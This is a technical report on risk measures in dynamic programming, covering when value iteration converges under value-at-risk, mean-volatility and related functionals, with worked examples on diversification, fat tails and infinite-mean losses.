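Shen and colleagues also place the discount factor outside the risk map, writing βU[f(S')] instead of U[βf(S')]. The contraction proof works for both. The choice matters for entropic utility, where discounting every reward back to the starting date can make the best rule change over time. For value-at-risk, all these versions are equal because it is positively homogeneous.

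### Unbounded rewards, where concavity first matters

Inventories, portfolios and insured losses often have no natural limit. The usual approach is then to define the gap d between two guesses f and g as the largest value of |f(s) − g(s)|/w(s), where the weight w(s) ≥ 1 grows with the state. Step 1 of the proof becomes f ≤ g + d·w. Cash-invariance no longer applies at step 4, because the amount to take out of U is βd·w(S'), which depends on tomorrow's state and so is not known today.

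For the average this causes no difficulty, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. If the average of w(S') is at most α·w(s), with αβ below 1, then T is a contraction in the weighted sense. For a coherent measure ρ of losses, Bäuerle and Glauner use the inequality

|ρ(X) − ρ(Y)| ≤ ρ(|X − Y|).

It holds because X = Y + (X − Y), and a coherent measure never gives a combined position more risk than the sum of its parts' risks. For a positively homogeneous measure, this property is equivalent to concavity of the corresponding utility.

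Value-at-risk, stated as a loss, can violate the inequality VaR(X) − VaR(Y) ≤ VaR(X − Y). Suppose events A and B each have a 4% chance and cannot happen together. Let X be a loss of $100 if A or B happens, and Y a loss of $100 if B happens, so that X − Y is a loss of $100 if A happens. At the 5% level, X has a value-at-risk of $100 because its chance of loss is 8%. Y and X − Y each have a value-at-risk of zero because their chances of loss are only 4%. The left side of the inequality is therefore $100 and the right side is zero.

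With the same numbers, the weighted gap grows. Suppose tomorrow's state is A or B with a chance of 4% each and C otherwise. State A has weight 2, and all other states, including today's, have weight 1. Guess f assigns −2 to A and B, guess g assigns −2 to B only, and both assign 0 to every other state. They differ by 2 in state A only, so the weighted gap is 1. With no reward today and β = 0.8, VaR_5% gives today's state a value of −1.6 under f and 0 under g, so the weighted gap there is 1.6. This happens even though the weight's average tomorrow is only 1.04 and its value-at-risk, treated as a loss, is 1. The unweighted gap falls from 2 to 1.6, as the original proof guarantees.

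The weighted proof therefore fails for value-at-risk, but this does not show that value iteration diverges. One way to repair the proof is to assume that the weight w never grows by more than a factor K in one step. Then d·w(S') is at most dK·w(s), which is known today, so monotonicity and cash-invariance are again enough for the proof. T is a weighted contraction if βK is below 1.

A trader who can add at most 100 contracts a day meets this condition. If the weight is 1,000,000 plus the number of contracts held, it grows by at most 0.01% a day, so with β = 0.9998 the product βK is about 0.9999. If the quantiles of daily price changes stay within fixed limits in all market states, value iteration converges without any cap on the portfolio.

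In a more general version of this idea, Shen and colleagues bound any risk map from above by a coherent one and impose the weight condition on that bound. For value-at-risk and a continuous distribution of tomorrow's state, the bound is the worst case, because even a very rare loss can move the quantile by its full size if other losses have already used up the 5%. The weight condition must therefore cover all outcomes, including the worst 5% that value-at-risk ignores. It fails if the state has normally distributed shocks and the weight grows without limit in the direction of the shocks.

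Bäuerle and Glauner avoid this restriction in monotone models. In their model, restated for gains, the state is a single number, and a higher state never lowers the reward, leads to a lower next state or removes an available action. Rewards must be bounded above but not necessarily below. Tomorrow's value then increases with tomorrow's state, while the weight decreases with it. The value and the negative of the weight are therefore comonotone, so value-at-risk is additive for them, and the weight can be separated from U as its own value-at-risk. The condition is that this amount, treated as a loss, is at most α·w(s), with αβ below 1. Models with normally distributed shocks can satisfy it.

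The example with A and B shows what monotonicity adds. If the states are ordered B, A, C from lowest to highest, both guesses increase with the state. The weight must not fall as the state gets worse, so B needs a weight of at least 2. The chance of a weight of 2 or more is now 8%, so the value-at-risk of the weight is at least 2 instead of 1. Then αβ is at least 1.6, and the case correctly fails the condition.

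If, in addition, the reward in a monotone model depends on today's and tomorrow's states but not directly on the action, today's total is an increasing function of tomorrow's state. The value-at-risk of the total is then that function applied to the value-at-risk of tomorrow's state. Bäuerle and Glauner conclude that the best action is the one that gives tomorrow's state the highest value-at-risk, however long the horizon. The decision maker can therefore find the best rule by looking one step ahead, without computing V.

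## Mean-volatility: concave but not monotone

The contraction proof does not cover mean-volatility, and value iteration can diverge for it, even on a two-state chain.

### A free ticket with a negative value

Mean-volatility, U(X) = E[X] − λσ(X), is cash-invariant because adding a known sum c raises the mean by c and leaves the standard deviation σ unchanged. It is concave because the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations. The mixture αX + (1 − α)Y therefore has a standard deviation of at most ασ(X) + (1 − α)σ(Y), while its mean is αE[X] + (1 − α)E[Y].

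Suppose a trader with λ = 1 can have a free lottery ticket that pays $100 with probability 15%. The mean is $15 and the standard deviation is 100 × √(0.15 × 0.85) ≈ $35.7, so the ticket's utility is about −20.7, compared with 0 for having nothing. The trader turns the ticket down and, by cash-invariance, would pay up to about $20.70 to get rid of it.

A ticket that wins with chance q has a negative value whenever q is below λ²/(1 + λ²). This threshold is 50% for λ = 1 and about 73% for λ = 1.64, which matches a 5% value-at-risk for normal distributions.

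The same thing happens to ordinary positions. If one outcome x rises by a dollar, the standard deviation rises in proportion to the distance of x above the mean, so U falls when x lies more than σ/λ above the mean. The bookseller's four-copy order has mean 8.2 and standard deviation 8.07, so with λ = 1.64, raising any outcome above about 13.1 lowers the utility. If the supplier pays a $1 bonus on each of the four days in ten when the shop sells out, the best total rises from 16 to 17 and the utility falls from −5.04 to −5.28.

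### What the Bellman operator loses

The inequality ‖Tf − Tg‖ ≤ β‖f − g‖ does not hold in general for a cash-invariant objective that is not monotone. Benyamine and colleagues note that a monotone and cash-invariant functional is non-expansive, meaning that if two positions differ by at most d in every outcome, their utilities also differ by at most d. They trace this to a theorem that Crandall and Tartar published in 1980. Conversely, a cash-invariant functional that is non-expansive must be monotone, which can be proved in three lines.

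- Suppose that U is cash-invariant and non-expansive, and that X is at least Y in every outcome and at most M above it.
- Then X − M/2 differs from Y by at most M/2, so U(Y) − U(X − M/2) is at most M/2.
- By cash-invariance, the left-hand side is U(Y) − U(X) + M/2, so U(Y) is at most U(X).

A cash-invariant functional that is not monotone must therefore put the utilities of some pairs of payoffs further apart than the payoffs themselves ever are. For example, subtracting $50 from the ticket leaves a payoff of +50 or −50, but its utility is −70.7, which is 1.414 times as far from zero.

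That factor is almost the largest possible for λ = 1. Let Z = X − Y, and suppose that Z is never larger than d in absolute value. Since σ(Y) is at most σ(X) + σ(Z),

U(X) − U(Y) ≤ E[Z] + λσ(Z) ≤ √(1 + λ²) × √(E[Z]² + σ(Z)²) = √(1 + λ²) × √E[Z²] ≤ √(1 + λ²) × d.

The second inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. Discounting multiplies the gap by β, so the Bellman operator satisfies

‖Tf − Tg‖ ≤ β√(1 + λ²) ‖f − g‖.

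The factor is still below 1 when λ < √(1/β² − 1), and with bounded rewards value iteration then converges to a unique bounded solution. This limit on λ is about 0.33 for β = 0.95 and 0.14 for β = 0.99. For daily decisions with β = 0.9998 it is 0.02, far below the 1.64 that matches a 5% value-at-risk.

Convergence is also slower inside the safe range. With β = 0.95 and λ = 0.3, the guaranteed factor is 0.992 instead of 0.95, so halving the error may take 85 rounds instead of 14. A small λ does not restore monotonicity. At λ = 0.3, the trader still refuses a free ticket that wins less than 8% of the time.

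*Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)* (2026) gives a condition of the same kind for a Bellman operator that tracks the whole distribution of returns. A risk penalty with weight λ raises the contraction factor from β to β + λL, where L measures how sensitive the risk measure is to changes in the distribution. The guarantee again holds only if λ is small enough that β + λL < 1.

### A chain with no finite solution

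Above these limits the inequality guarantees nothing, but this does not mean that anything goes wrong. The following example, original to this report and calculated directly, shows that something can. State G pays $1 in every period forever. State B pays nothing and moves to G with probability 15% in each period. The decision maker has no choices, and β is 0.95.

G involves no chance, so V(G) = 1 + 0.95 V(G), which gives V(G) = 20. Write D for the gap V(G) − V(B). From B, tomorrow's value is V(B) with an extra D at a 15% chance, which is a ticket with prize D. The ticket's mean is 0.15D and its standard deviation is 0.357D. One round of value iteration therefore changes the gap to

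D ← 1 + 0.95 × (0.85 + 0.357λ) × D.

With λ = 1, the gap updates as D ← 1 + 1.147D, so starting from zero it grows to 1, then 2.15, then 3.46. As the gap widens, the chance of reaching G adds more volatility, which lowers V(B). V(B) is −0.20 after two rounds, −12 after ten, −86 after twenty and about −6,400 after fifty.

A better starting guess does not help, because the equation has no finite solution. If the gap D is positive, the equation is D = 1 + 1.147D, whose only solution is negative. If D is negative, the volatility term changes sign and the equation becomes D = 1 + 0.468D, whose only solution is positive.

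Yet every possible discounted total lies between 0 and 20, so any monetary utility would give B a value in that range, by monotonicity and cash-invariance. Mean-volatility gives 11.2 when it is applied once, to the whole total. Its value for B falls outside the range when it is applied at every step.

With λ = 1 and β = 0.95, the solution disappears for any chance between about 0.3% and 44%, not just 15%.

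| Functional U | V(B) |
|---|---|
| Expected value | 14.8 |
| Entropic utility, γ = 0.1 | 13.8 |
| Mean-volatility, λ = 0.3 | 9.0 |
| Value-at-risk, p = 5% | 0 |
| CVaR, p = 5% | 0 |
| Mean-volatility, λ = 0.5 | −23.7 |
| Mean-volatility, λ = 1 | no finite solution |

The entropic value has the discount inside U, as in the Bellman equation used so far. If the discount multiplies U from outside, as in *Beyond Expectation* (2026), the value is 13.7. That paper proves the contraction for both risk-averse and risk-seeking entropic utility, since both are monotone and cash-invariant.

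Value-at-risk and CVaR are both 0 because the next state is still B in 85% of cases, which include the worst 5%. A decision maker who uses either measure is therefore indifferent to the chance of reaching G, whereas one who uses mean-volatility with λ = 1 wants to avoid it.

In this chain, value iteration stops converging at λ ≈ 0.57, but the results become unreasonable at λ ≈ 0.42, where V(B) reaches 0 and the trader starts to refuse a 15% ticket. Between these two values, value iteration still converges to a solution of the equation, and that solution gives B a negative value even though B can never lose money.

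Adding a choice can hide the problem. Suppose the decision maker in B may also lock the door and stay there. With λ = 1, value iteration now converges at once to V(B) = 0, and the best rule is to lock the door in every period. This result looks sensible, but the decision maker gives up $1 per period forever and saves nothing by doing so.

### Why practitioners keep it

Mean-volatility is popular partly because it reduces a decision to two familiar numbers. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (*From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, 1999) point out that the trade-off between them is easy to analyse and to draw. Its close relative mean-variance, E[X] − (θ/2) × variance, also has a closed formula for the best portfolio. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (*Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, working paper 2004, journal article 2009) attribute the success of mean-variance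 to this tractability and to its clear meaning.

In many models, the lack of monotonicity also has no effect. If two positions are normally distributed and one is at least as good as the other in every outcome, they must have the same standard deviation, so mean-volatility ranks them correctly for any λ. If rewards are independent of the state, the value is the same in every state, and V = U(R)/(1 − β) solves the Bellman equation for any λ. *Continuous-Time Portfolio Choice Under Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences* shows that the classical mean-variance problem and its monotone version have the same optimal strategies for an investor who trades continuously in a market with a non-tradable source of risk.

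Ogryczak and Ruszczyński show that, for symmetric distributions, mean-volatility agrees with second-degree stochastic dominance up to λ = 1. X dominates Y in this sense if every risk-averse person who prefers more money to less would choose X. The agreement fails beyond λ = 1. A coin toss that pays $4 or nothing is clearly better than one that pays $2 or nothing, but both have a utility of 0 at λ = 1, and the better bet has the lower utility at any larger λ.

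For skewed distributions, the limit on λ depends on the best outcomes. If no outcome lies more than h standard deviations above the mean, mean-volatility is safe up to λ = 1/h. For the 15% ticket, h is 2.38, which gives the 0.42 found above. With n equally likely scenarios, h can be as large as √(n − 1), so the worst-case limit over all positions is 1/3 for ten scenarios and about 0.03 for 1,000 days of market history. In 1972, Porter and Gaumnitz compared more than 900 portfolios of securities picked at random from Chicago price data and found that mean-variance and dominance led to similar choices. The two criteria disagreed mainly on portfolios with a low mean and a low variance, which mean-variance kept and dominance eliminated. Such portfolios correspond to a large penalty on risk.

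A hedging desk is less well protected, because options make payoffs strongly skewed. An example from Maccheroni and colleagues shows the effect on a portfolio. A safe asset returns the money invested, and a risky asset returns 0.97, 0.99, 1.01, 1.03 or 1.05 times the money, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. With θ = 10, a mean-variance investor puts 2.08 times their wealth into the risky asset. Raising the best return from 1.05 to 1.10 only improves the asset, but the holding falls to 1.36. It falls to 0.25 when the best return is 1.50, and to 0.06 when it is 3.

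Mean-volatility gives an even more abrupt result with the same asset. For λ = 0.4, borrowing $100 to buy it has a utility of 12 cents when the best return is 1.05 and −47 cents when it is 1.50, so an investor who would buy the asset refuses it when its best return rises.

Over several periods, an investor can even improve mean-variance efficiency by discarding money. *Semimartingale Theory of Monotone Mean-Variance Portfolio Allocation* (Černý, 2019) characterises exactly when setting aside a non-negative cash flow improves the efficiency of the remaining wealth.

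### Penalising only the downside

One repair is to penalize only outcomes below the mean. The standard semideviation σ⁻(X) is the square root of the average of (E[X] − X)², with outcomes above the mean counting as zero. Mean-semideviation, U(X) = E[X] − κσ⁻(X), is cash-invariant and concave for the same reasons as mean-volatility.

The utility E[X] − κσ⁻(X) is also monotone if κ is at most 1. If X = Y + Z, where Z is never negative, then σ⁻(X) is at most σ⁻(Y) + σ⁻(Z). Since Z cannot fall below its mean by more than the mean itself, σ⁻(Z) is at most E[Z]. Adding Z therefore raises the mean by E[Z] and the penalty by at most κE[Z], so the utility does not fall. The ordinary standard deviation of a non-negative payoff can exceed its mean, and for the ticket it is 35.7 against a mean of 15.

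Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove the stronger result that mean-semideviation agrees with second-degree dominance for κ up to 1, and that no larger κ works for all distributions. With κ = 1.1, the 15% ticket has a utility of about −0.2. Buehler and colleagues list the downside versions of mean-volatility and mean-variance as non-monotone. That is right for the semivariance and for the semideviation with κ above 1, but not for the semideviation with κ up to 1.

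With κ = 1, the value of state B in the chain is 3.6, and value iteration converges at the usual rate for any β below 1. For a normal distribution, however, κ = 1 is the same as mean-volatility with λ = 0.71, which corresponds to value-at-risk at about 24%. A trader therefore cannot be as cautious with a semideviation as with a 5% value-at-risk.

### Capping the best outcomes

Maccheroni and colleagues repair mean-variance instead. It is monotone as long as no outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1/θ. For other positions, they cap the outcomes at the highest level κ at which the capped position satisfies this condition, and apply mean-variance to the result. The outcome is the smallest monotone functional that agrees with mean-variance wherever mean-variance is itself monotone, and also the closest monotone approximation to it. An equivalent formula is

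U(X) = min over probability distributions Q of E_Q[X] + C(Q)/(2θ),

where C(Q) measures how far Q departs from the original probabilities P, as the P-average of (dQ/dP)², minus 1. An average under any Q is monotone and cash-invariant, and adding a penalty and taking the minimum preserves both properties, as well as concavity.

In the portfolio example, the monotone investor reduces the holding from 2.08 to 1.84 when the best return rises to 1.10, and keeps it there however high the return goes, because the cap removes the extra gain from the calculation.

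Buehler and colleagues' theorem also applies directly to this repair. Their list of optimized certainty equivalents includes one based on a quadratic utility that stays flat after its peak, which is the monotone mean-variance functional when λ = θ. *On the computation of optimal monotone mean-variance portfolios (2012)* uses the same connection to simplify the search for the optimal portfolio.

In the chain with θ = 0.1, the Bellman equation for ordinary mean-variance has two solutions for state B, 13.6 and −7.0. Value iteration converges to 13.6 when started from zero, but diverges if the starting guess for G exceeds that for B by more than about 27. With the monotone version, 13.6 is the only solution, and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess.

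Capping the payoff stops the investor from preferring less money, but leaves them indifferent to gains above the cap. Take four equally likely states and θ = 2. A payoff of 1, 2, 3 or 4 has a mean-variance utility of 1.25, while the better payoff of 1, 2, 3 or 5 has a utility of only 0.56. Under the monotone version, the cap is 2.5 for both payoffs, and both have a utility of 1.625. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang and Chen, 2024) extends the approach to preferences under which a better payoff always has a strictly higher utility.

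## What value-at-risk loses by not being concave

Value-at-risk never falls when a payoff improves, but because it is not concave, it can fall when a trader diversifies. Mean-volatility is concave but can fall when a payoff improves.

### Two bonds

The following example is original to this report. Two bonds default independently, and each has a 96% chance of gaining $2 and a 4% chance of losing $100. A trader can put all the money into one bond or half into each.

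Consider two independent bonds, each of which gains $2 with probability 96% and loses $100 with probability 4%. For either bond alone, the chance of an outcome below 2 is 4%, which is under 5%, so VaR_5% is 2. A trader who puts half in each gains $2 if both bonds pay (92.16%), loses $49 if exactly one defaults (7.68%) and loses $100 if both default (0.16%). The chance of an outcome below 2 is now 7.84%, which is over 5%, so VaR_5% falls to −49. Concavity would require it to be at least 2, the average of the bonds' separate values.

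| Functional U | One bond | Half in each |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −2.08 | −2.08 |
| Value-at-risk, p = 5% | 2 | −49 |
| CVaR, p = 5% | −79.6 | −50.6 |
| Entropic utility, γ = 0.1 | −67.8 | −38.4 |
| Mean-volatility, λ = 1 | −22.1 | −16.2 |

The mix has the same mean as one bond and less spread, and all three concave functionals give it a higher value. Value-at-risk rises only slowly as the portfolio is split over more bonds. VaR_5% is −18.4 for an equal split over 10 independent bonds and −5.14 for one over 100, both still below the single bond's 2.

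The penalty appears only for tail levels p between 4% and 7.84%. At p = 3%, value-at-risk assigns −100 to one bond and −49 to the mix, so it ranks the mix higher. At p = 10%, it assigns 2 to both.

Because value-at-risk is positively homogeneous, its lack of concavity also affects sums of positions. Two traders who hold one whole bond each have a VaR_5% of 2, while their firm has a VaR_5% of −98. A firm therefore cannot limit its total risk just by setting a VaR limit for each desk.

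### A value above the average

The bond loses $2.08 on average, but its VaR_5% is $2. Value-at-risk is therefore not risk-averse as Buehler and colleagues define it, which requires that U(X) never exceed E[X]. If a trader may buy one bond each day and the discount factor β is 0.8, value iteration with value-at-risk converges at the usual rate to 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10, but the expected discounted result of buying a bond every day is −10.4.

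Concavity alone would not prevent this. Buehler and colleagues point out that an average under the wrong probabilities is concave and can still exceed the true average. Jia, Xia and Zhao (2020), in *Monetary Risk Measures*, identify three properties a monetary measure needs to agree with second-degree stochastic dominance, the ranking that all risk-averse people share. It must depend only on the distribution, have the Fatou property and satisfy a weak form of concavity that applies only to mixtures of identically distributed positions. Value-at-risk has the first two properties, but the two bonds, which are identically distributed, show that it lacks the third.

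To see why the three together rule out a value above the average, take a bounded position X and average 2, 4, 8 and more independent copies of it. Each doubling averages two positions with the same distribution, so the utility cannot fall. The averages converge to E[X], and by the Fatou property the utility of the limit is at least as high as the utility of each average. Hence E[X] = U(E[X]) ≥ U(X). For value-at-risk, the argument fails at the first doubling, where the utility falls from 2 to −49.

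Proposition 1 of *Deep Bellman Hedging*, which concerns the total-return value of a portfolio hedged over its whole life, uses this inequality. If trading from an empty portfolio can earn an expected profit of at most a finite K, then the utility of any portfolio under any trading rule is at most its expected gain without trading, plus K. The proof replaces U with the expectation, which is valid because U is never higher.

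With value-at-risk the conclusion is false. Suppose that the first bond is the only instrument, and that traders can buy it but not sell it short. The best expected profit is zero, from not trading, so K = 0. But n bonds have a VaR_5% of 2n, which grows without limit. Buying the bond also violates the finite-rewards condition in the theorem on the Bellman equation. For a risk-averse utility, a limit on expected rewards guarantees that condition, but with value-at-risk the modeller has to ensure it separately.

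### The event that value-at-risk ignores

The failure has a simple structure. Value-at-risk is the worst outcome that remains after the decision maker has ignored the most convenient event of probability at most p:

VaR_p(X) = max over events A with P(A) ≤ p of [the worst outcome of X outside A].

To prove this, write q for VaR_p(X). Ignoring the event that X is below q is allowed, since its chance is at most p, and the worst remaining outcome is at least q. Conversely, if m is the worst outcome outside some allowed A, then X can be below m only inside A. So P(X < m) is at most p, m is a floor, and q is at least m. ("Worst" disregards outcomes of probability zero.)

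For a fixed event A, a position's worst value outside A is a concave utility, because a mixture of two positions is worth at least the same mixture of their worst values everywhere outside A. Value-at-risk is the maximum of these utilities over the allowed events A, and a maximum of concave functions need not be concave.

In the example, let A₁ and A₂ be the defaults of the first and second bonds. If A₁ is ignored, the first bond is worth 2, the second −100 and the mix −49, halfway between. Ignoring A₂ instead swaps the values of the two bonds and leaves the mix at −49. A trader who holds only one bond can ignore its default, but a trader who holds both would have to ignore the union of A₁ and A₂, which has a probability of 7.84%.

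The same reasoning gives a weaker guarantee that always holds. If A serves for X at level p and B serves for Y at level q, ignoring both costs at most p + q, so

VaR_{p+q}(X + Y) ≥ VaR_p(X) + VaR_q(Y).

An equal mix of two positions is therefore worth at least as much at level 2p as the average of the two positions at level p. The two bonds at 10% satisfy this with equality, because their mix is worth 2. For an equal mix of ten positions, the average of their values at 5% is guaranteed only to be a lower bound on the mix's median.

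By contrast, a concave utility with positive homogeneity, such as CVaR, is the lowest average payoff over a set of probability models. For CVaR_5%, the set contains every model that multiplies the probability of any event by at most 20. The worst model for the first bond raises its default chance from 4% to 80%, which gives 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 2 = −79.6. Another model does the same for the second bond. No single model in the set can make both defaults that likely, and the worst model for the mix gives −50.6.

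CVaR values a position under the most pessimistic model in a set. When two positions are mixed, a single model must apply to both, and it may not be the worst one for each, so the mix is worth at least the weighted average of their separate values. Value-at-risk instead ignores an event of limited probability, chosen to make the worst remaining outcome as good as possible. The best event to ignore may differ between the two positions, but the mix allows only one choice, so it can be worth less than the weighted average. Maximizing value-at-risk in a decision problem therefore means searching over events to ignore as well as over actions.

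### Every monetary utility is a maximum of concave ones

Jia and colleagues prove that every monetary risk measure, not only value-at-risk, is the lower envelope of a family of convex ones. Equivalently, every monetary utility is a maximum of concave, monotone, cash-invariant functionals. This extends a result on value-at-risk from the 1999 paper in which Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath introduced coherent risk measures.

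In their proof, U_Z(X) is the largest sum m that a trader can take out of X and still have at least Z in every outcome, where Z is any acceptable position, meaning one with U(Z) ≥ 0. U_Z(X) equals the worst outcome of X − Z, so it is concave, monotone and cash-invariant in X. If X is at least Z + m, then U(X) ≥ U(Z) + m ≥ m, so U_Z(X) never exceeds U(X). Choosing Z = X − U(X) gives equality, so U is the maximum of the functions U_Z.

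If U is concave, mixtures of acceptable positions are acceptable too. We can then use a minimax theorem to swap the maximum over Z and the worst case over probability models, which gives the usual representation of U as a worst case over models. Value-at-risk is not concave, since each bond is acceptable at the 5% level but their mix is not.

Jia and colleagues add that the concave pieces cannot all depend only on the distribution of X, even though value-at-risk does. A concave monetary utility that depends only on the distribution agrees with second-degree dominance, so it gives the bond at most −2.08. The maximum of any number of such utilities is therefore also at most −2.08 and cannot reach 2. At least some of the pieces have to refer to particular events, such as the default of the first bond.

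### Normal and elliptical returns

The lack of concavity has no effect for linear portfolios of jointly normal returns. The return of such a portfolio is normal, so its VaR_5% is mean-volatility with a multiplier λ of 1.645, which is concave.

The argument needs only that all portfolios share one standardised distribution and differ in centre and scale. Returns with this property are elliptical, and the multivariate Student-t is the usual example. The multiplier depends on the distribution. For a Student-t with three degrees of freedom it is 1.36 standard deviations at the 5% level and 2.62 at the 1% level, against 1.645 and 2.33 for the normal. In every case p must be below 50%, because above that the multiplier changes sign and value-at-risk penalises every reduction in spread.

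A dynamic problem rarely stays inside this family, because the Bellman equation applies U to R + βV(S'), and V is usually not linear in the state. Suppose two stock indices are normal and independent, and a trader sells a contract on each that earns $2 unless the index falls by more than 1.75 standard deviations, in which case the trader loses $100. Each index has a 4% chance of falling that far, so the two contracts have the same payoff distribution as the two bonds. A value function can create the same sudden drop without any option in the portfolio, for instance if a lender withdraws credit once the collateral falls below a threshold.

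One case survives non-linearity. Value-at-risk is additive for comonotone positions, so mixing them neither gains nor loses anything.

Some banks estimate value-at-risk by fitting a normal distribution with mean zero to past results and reading off its quantile. *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) shows that this procedure computes a multiple of the root mean square of the results, whatever their true distribution. A gain of $100 therefore adds as much to the measured risk as a loss of $100. The estimate for a combined portfolio never exceeds the sum of the estimates for its parts, but the estimate is neither monotone nor cash-invariant, so the contraction proof does not cover it.

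### Fat tails

Market returns have fatter tails than the normal distribution, so traders cannot rely on the normal case alone. *Fat Tails, VaR and Subadditivity* (Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2012) studies returns whose chance of a loss beyond x shrinks roughly like x^(−α), where α is the tail index. A smaller α means a fatter tail, and the mean is finite if α is above 1.

If two returns jointly have power-law tails with exponent α above 1, then sufficiently deep in the tail the value-at-risk of the pair is below the sum of the separate values-at-risk. This holds for almost any form of dependence between the returns. The proof uses the fact that far out in the tail, a portfolio's loss quantile behaves like a norm with exponent α, which satisfies the triangle inequality only when α is at least 1. For two independent losses with the same tail, the pair's value-at-risk is about 2^(1/α)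 times that of one loss. For α = 3 that is 1.26 times, compared with 2 times for the sum of the separate values.

There is no general threshold for "sufficiently deep", and even at the levels banks use, the value-at-risk of a combined position can be lower than the sum of the separate values. Daníelsson and colleagues give the example of two independent assets with standard normal returns, each with an extra 0.9% chance of a shock of −10. Each asset alone has a VaR_1% of −3.1, because the shock's probability is below 1%. The two together have a VaR_1% of −9.8, compared with −6.2 for the sum of the separate values. Daníelsson and colleagues consider this case especially relevant to credit risk, where the shock corresponds to a default.

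Estimating value-at-risk can cause further failures of concavity. Historical simulation, a common method, takes the quantile from a sorted sample. Daníelsson and colleagues drew ten million samples of Student-t returns with a tail index of 3 for each setting. With 300 observations at the 1% level, the estimate penalised diversification in 1.5% of samples when the assets were independent and in 7.8% when their correlation was 0.5. With 1,000 observations, these figures fell to 0.02% and 1.8%. The failures occur because only a few observations determine a quantile so far into the tail.

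Fitting a power law to a larger part of the tail removes most of these errors. In one comparison with a tail index of 2, it cut the violations from 926 to 4 per 100,000 samples.

They also examined 49,141 pairs of S&P 500 stocks, with 5,000 daily returns each, using historical simulation and a power law fitted to the tail. At the 1% level, no pair violated subadditivity under either method. At 0.1%, where about five days determine the historical estimate, 410 pairs violated it under historical simulation and 59 or 89 under the power law, depending on how much of the tail they fitted. *Subadditivity Re–Examined* (2005), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that there was no reason to choose a more complicated measure solely on these grounds.

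That conclusion is well supported for portfolios of stocks, but it does not carry over to options, loans or a value function with sudden drops, where losses occur in large jumps, as they do for the two bonds.

### Infinite means

Diversification can increase risk when the mean loss is infinite, as it is for the Pareto distribution P(X > x) = x^(−α), x ≥ 1, with α ≤ 1. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove that a weighted average of independent losses with this distribution is more likely than a single loss to exceed any given threshold above 1. Spreading the risk makes each loss smaller but more frequent, and the higher frequency outweighs the smaller size.

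For α = 1 and two losses with equal weights, we can show directly that the average is more likely than a single loss to exceed any x > 1. The average exceeds x whenever either loss exceeds u = 2x − 1, because the other loss is at least 1. The probability that either loss exceeds u is 2/u − 1/u². A single loss exceeds x with probability 1/x = 2/(u + 1), which is smaller for every u > 1.

For α = 1/2, a single loss exceeds x with probability 1/√x for x ≥ 1, and the average of two independent losses exceeds x with probability exactly √(2x − 1)/x. At the 5% level, one whole loss has a value-at-risk of −400, while a position holding half of each loss has a value-at-risk of about −799.5. Concavity would require the second figure to be at least −400.

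Value-at-risk correctly penalises diversification here. Anyone who prefers smaller losses, and whose preferences can rank these positions, would keep the single loss. The concave utilities of the earlier comparison cannot rank them, because a concave monetary utility that depends only on the distribution is never above the average, which here is minus infinity. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that value-at-risk stays finite, so an insurer with such losses every year can still run value iteration with it.

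*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) points out that diversification is the better choice if the same variables represent profits instead of losses. Value-at-risk then favours the mix at every level.

Chen and colleagues show that if identically distributed losses have a finite mean, an average of them can have a worse value-at-risk than a single loss at every level only if the losses are all equal. Value-at-risk averaged over all levels is the mean, and the mix has the same mean as each part. So if the mix has a worse value-at-risk than its parts at some levels, it must have a better one at others, as it does for the bonds below 4%.

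Caps on losses make this boundary less clear. If a contract caps the total loss of a pool, the mean becomes finite, but the comparison still holds because capping both totals at the same amount does not reverse their order. If the contract caps each loss separately, the comparison may not hold.

Chen and colleagues credit Ibragimov with showing the same pattern for one-sided stable distributions in 2005, and a related one for symmetric stable distributions in 2009. In the symmetric case without a finite mean, the mix is more spread out on both sides, so value-at-risk penalises it for p below 50% and rewards it for p above 50%. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) lists further extensions, including one to super-Fréchet distributions. Models with infinite means appear in work on catastrophes, operational losses and nuclear accidents, but Daníelsson and colleagues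 report that most financial assets appear to have a finite mean.

### The defence from statistical robustness

Cont and colleagues defend value-at-risk on different grounds. A bank does not know the distribution of its losses, so it estimates the distribution and then applies a risk measure to the estimate. They call this procedure robust if a small change in the true distribution causes only a small change in the distribution of the resulting risk estimate, however large the sample. Historical value-at-risk is robust for any loss distribution whose relevant quantile is unique. Historical CVaR is not robust for any loss distribution if the small changes considered can lead to any nearby distribution with a finite mean.

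The conflict between concavity and robustness holds for every functional that averages value-at-risk over different tail levels with a fixed set of weights. Such a functional is concave only if the weights never increase as the level rises, so the worst outcomes must carry the most weight. It is robust only if the weights vanish near the two extreme levels, and no set of weights meets both conditions.

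Cont and colleagues compare value-at-risk and CVaR on 1,000 loss scenarios for a derivatives portfolio. At the 99% level, value-at-risk was $8.887 million and CVaR was $9.291 million. By their formulas, adding one scenario with a loss of $20 million would raise CVaR by about $1.1 million, or 12%, because CVaR averages roughly the ten worst scenarios. Value-at-risk would move to the next scenario in the list, a rise of at most $0.4 million. If the extra loss were $200 million, CVaR would rise by about $19 million and value-at-risk by the same small amount as before.

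This defence is weaker in dynamic programming when rewards are bounded, because the proof that CVaR is not robust uses arbitrarily large losses. If rewards are bounded, so is V, and one extra scenario among n can change CVaR by at most about the full range of outcomes divided by np. Cont and colleagues also describe a robust functional that barely differs from CVaR in a finite sample. It averages value-at-risk over levels from slightly above zero up to p.

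When outcomes are discrete, value-at-risk can be less stable than CVaR because its estimate jumps, as it did for the bookseller's simulated days. Among samples of 1,000 past outcomes of the first bond, about one in twenty contains more than 50 defaults, which moves the VaR_5% estimate from 2 to −100. Each additional default moves the CVaR estimate by only about $2.

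## Choosing the best action when the objective is not concave

The convergence proof assumes that the best action can be found in every state and every round of value iteration. With a concave utility and a suitable model, a local search is enough to find it. The search starts at any allowed action and keeps moving to a slightly better one nearby until there is none. With value-at-risk, the same search can stop at a poor action.

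### How the Bellman operator preserves concavity

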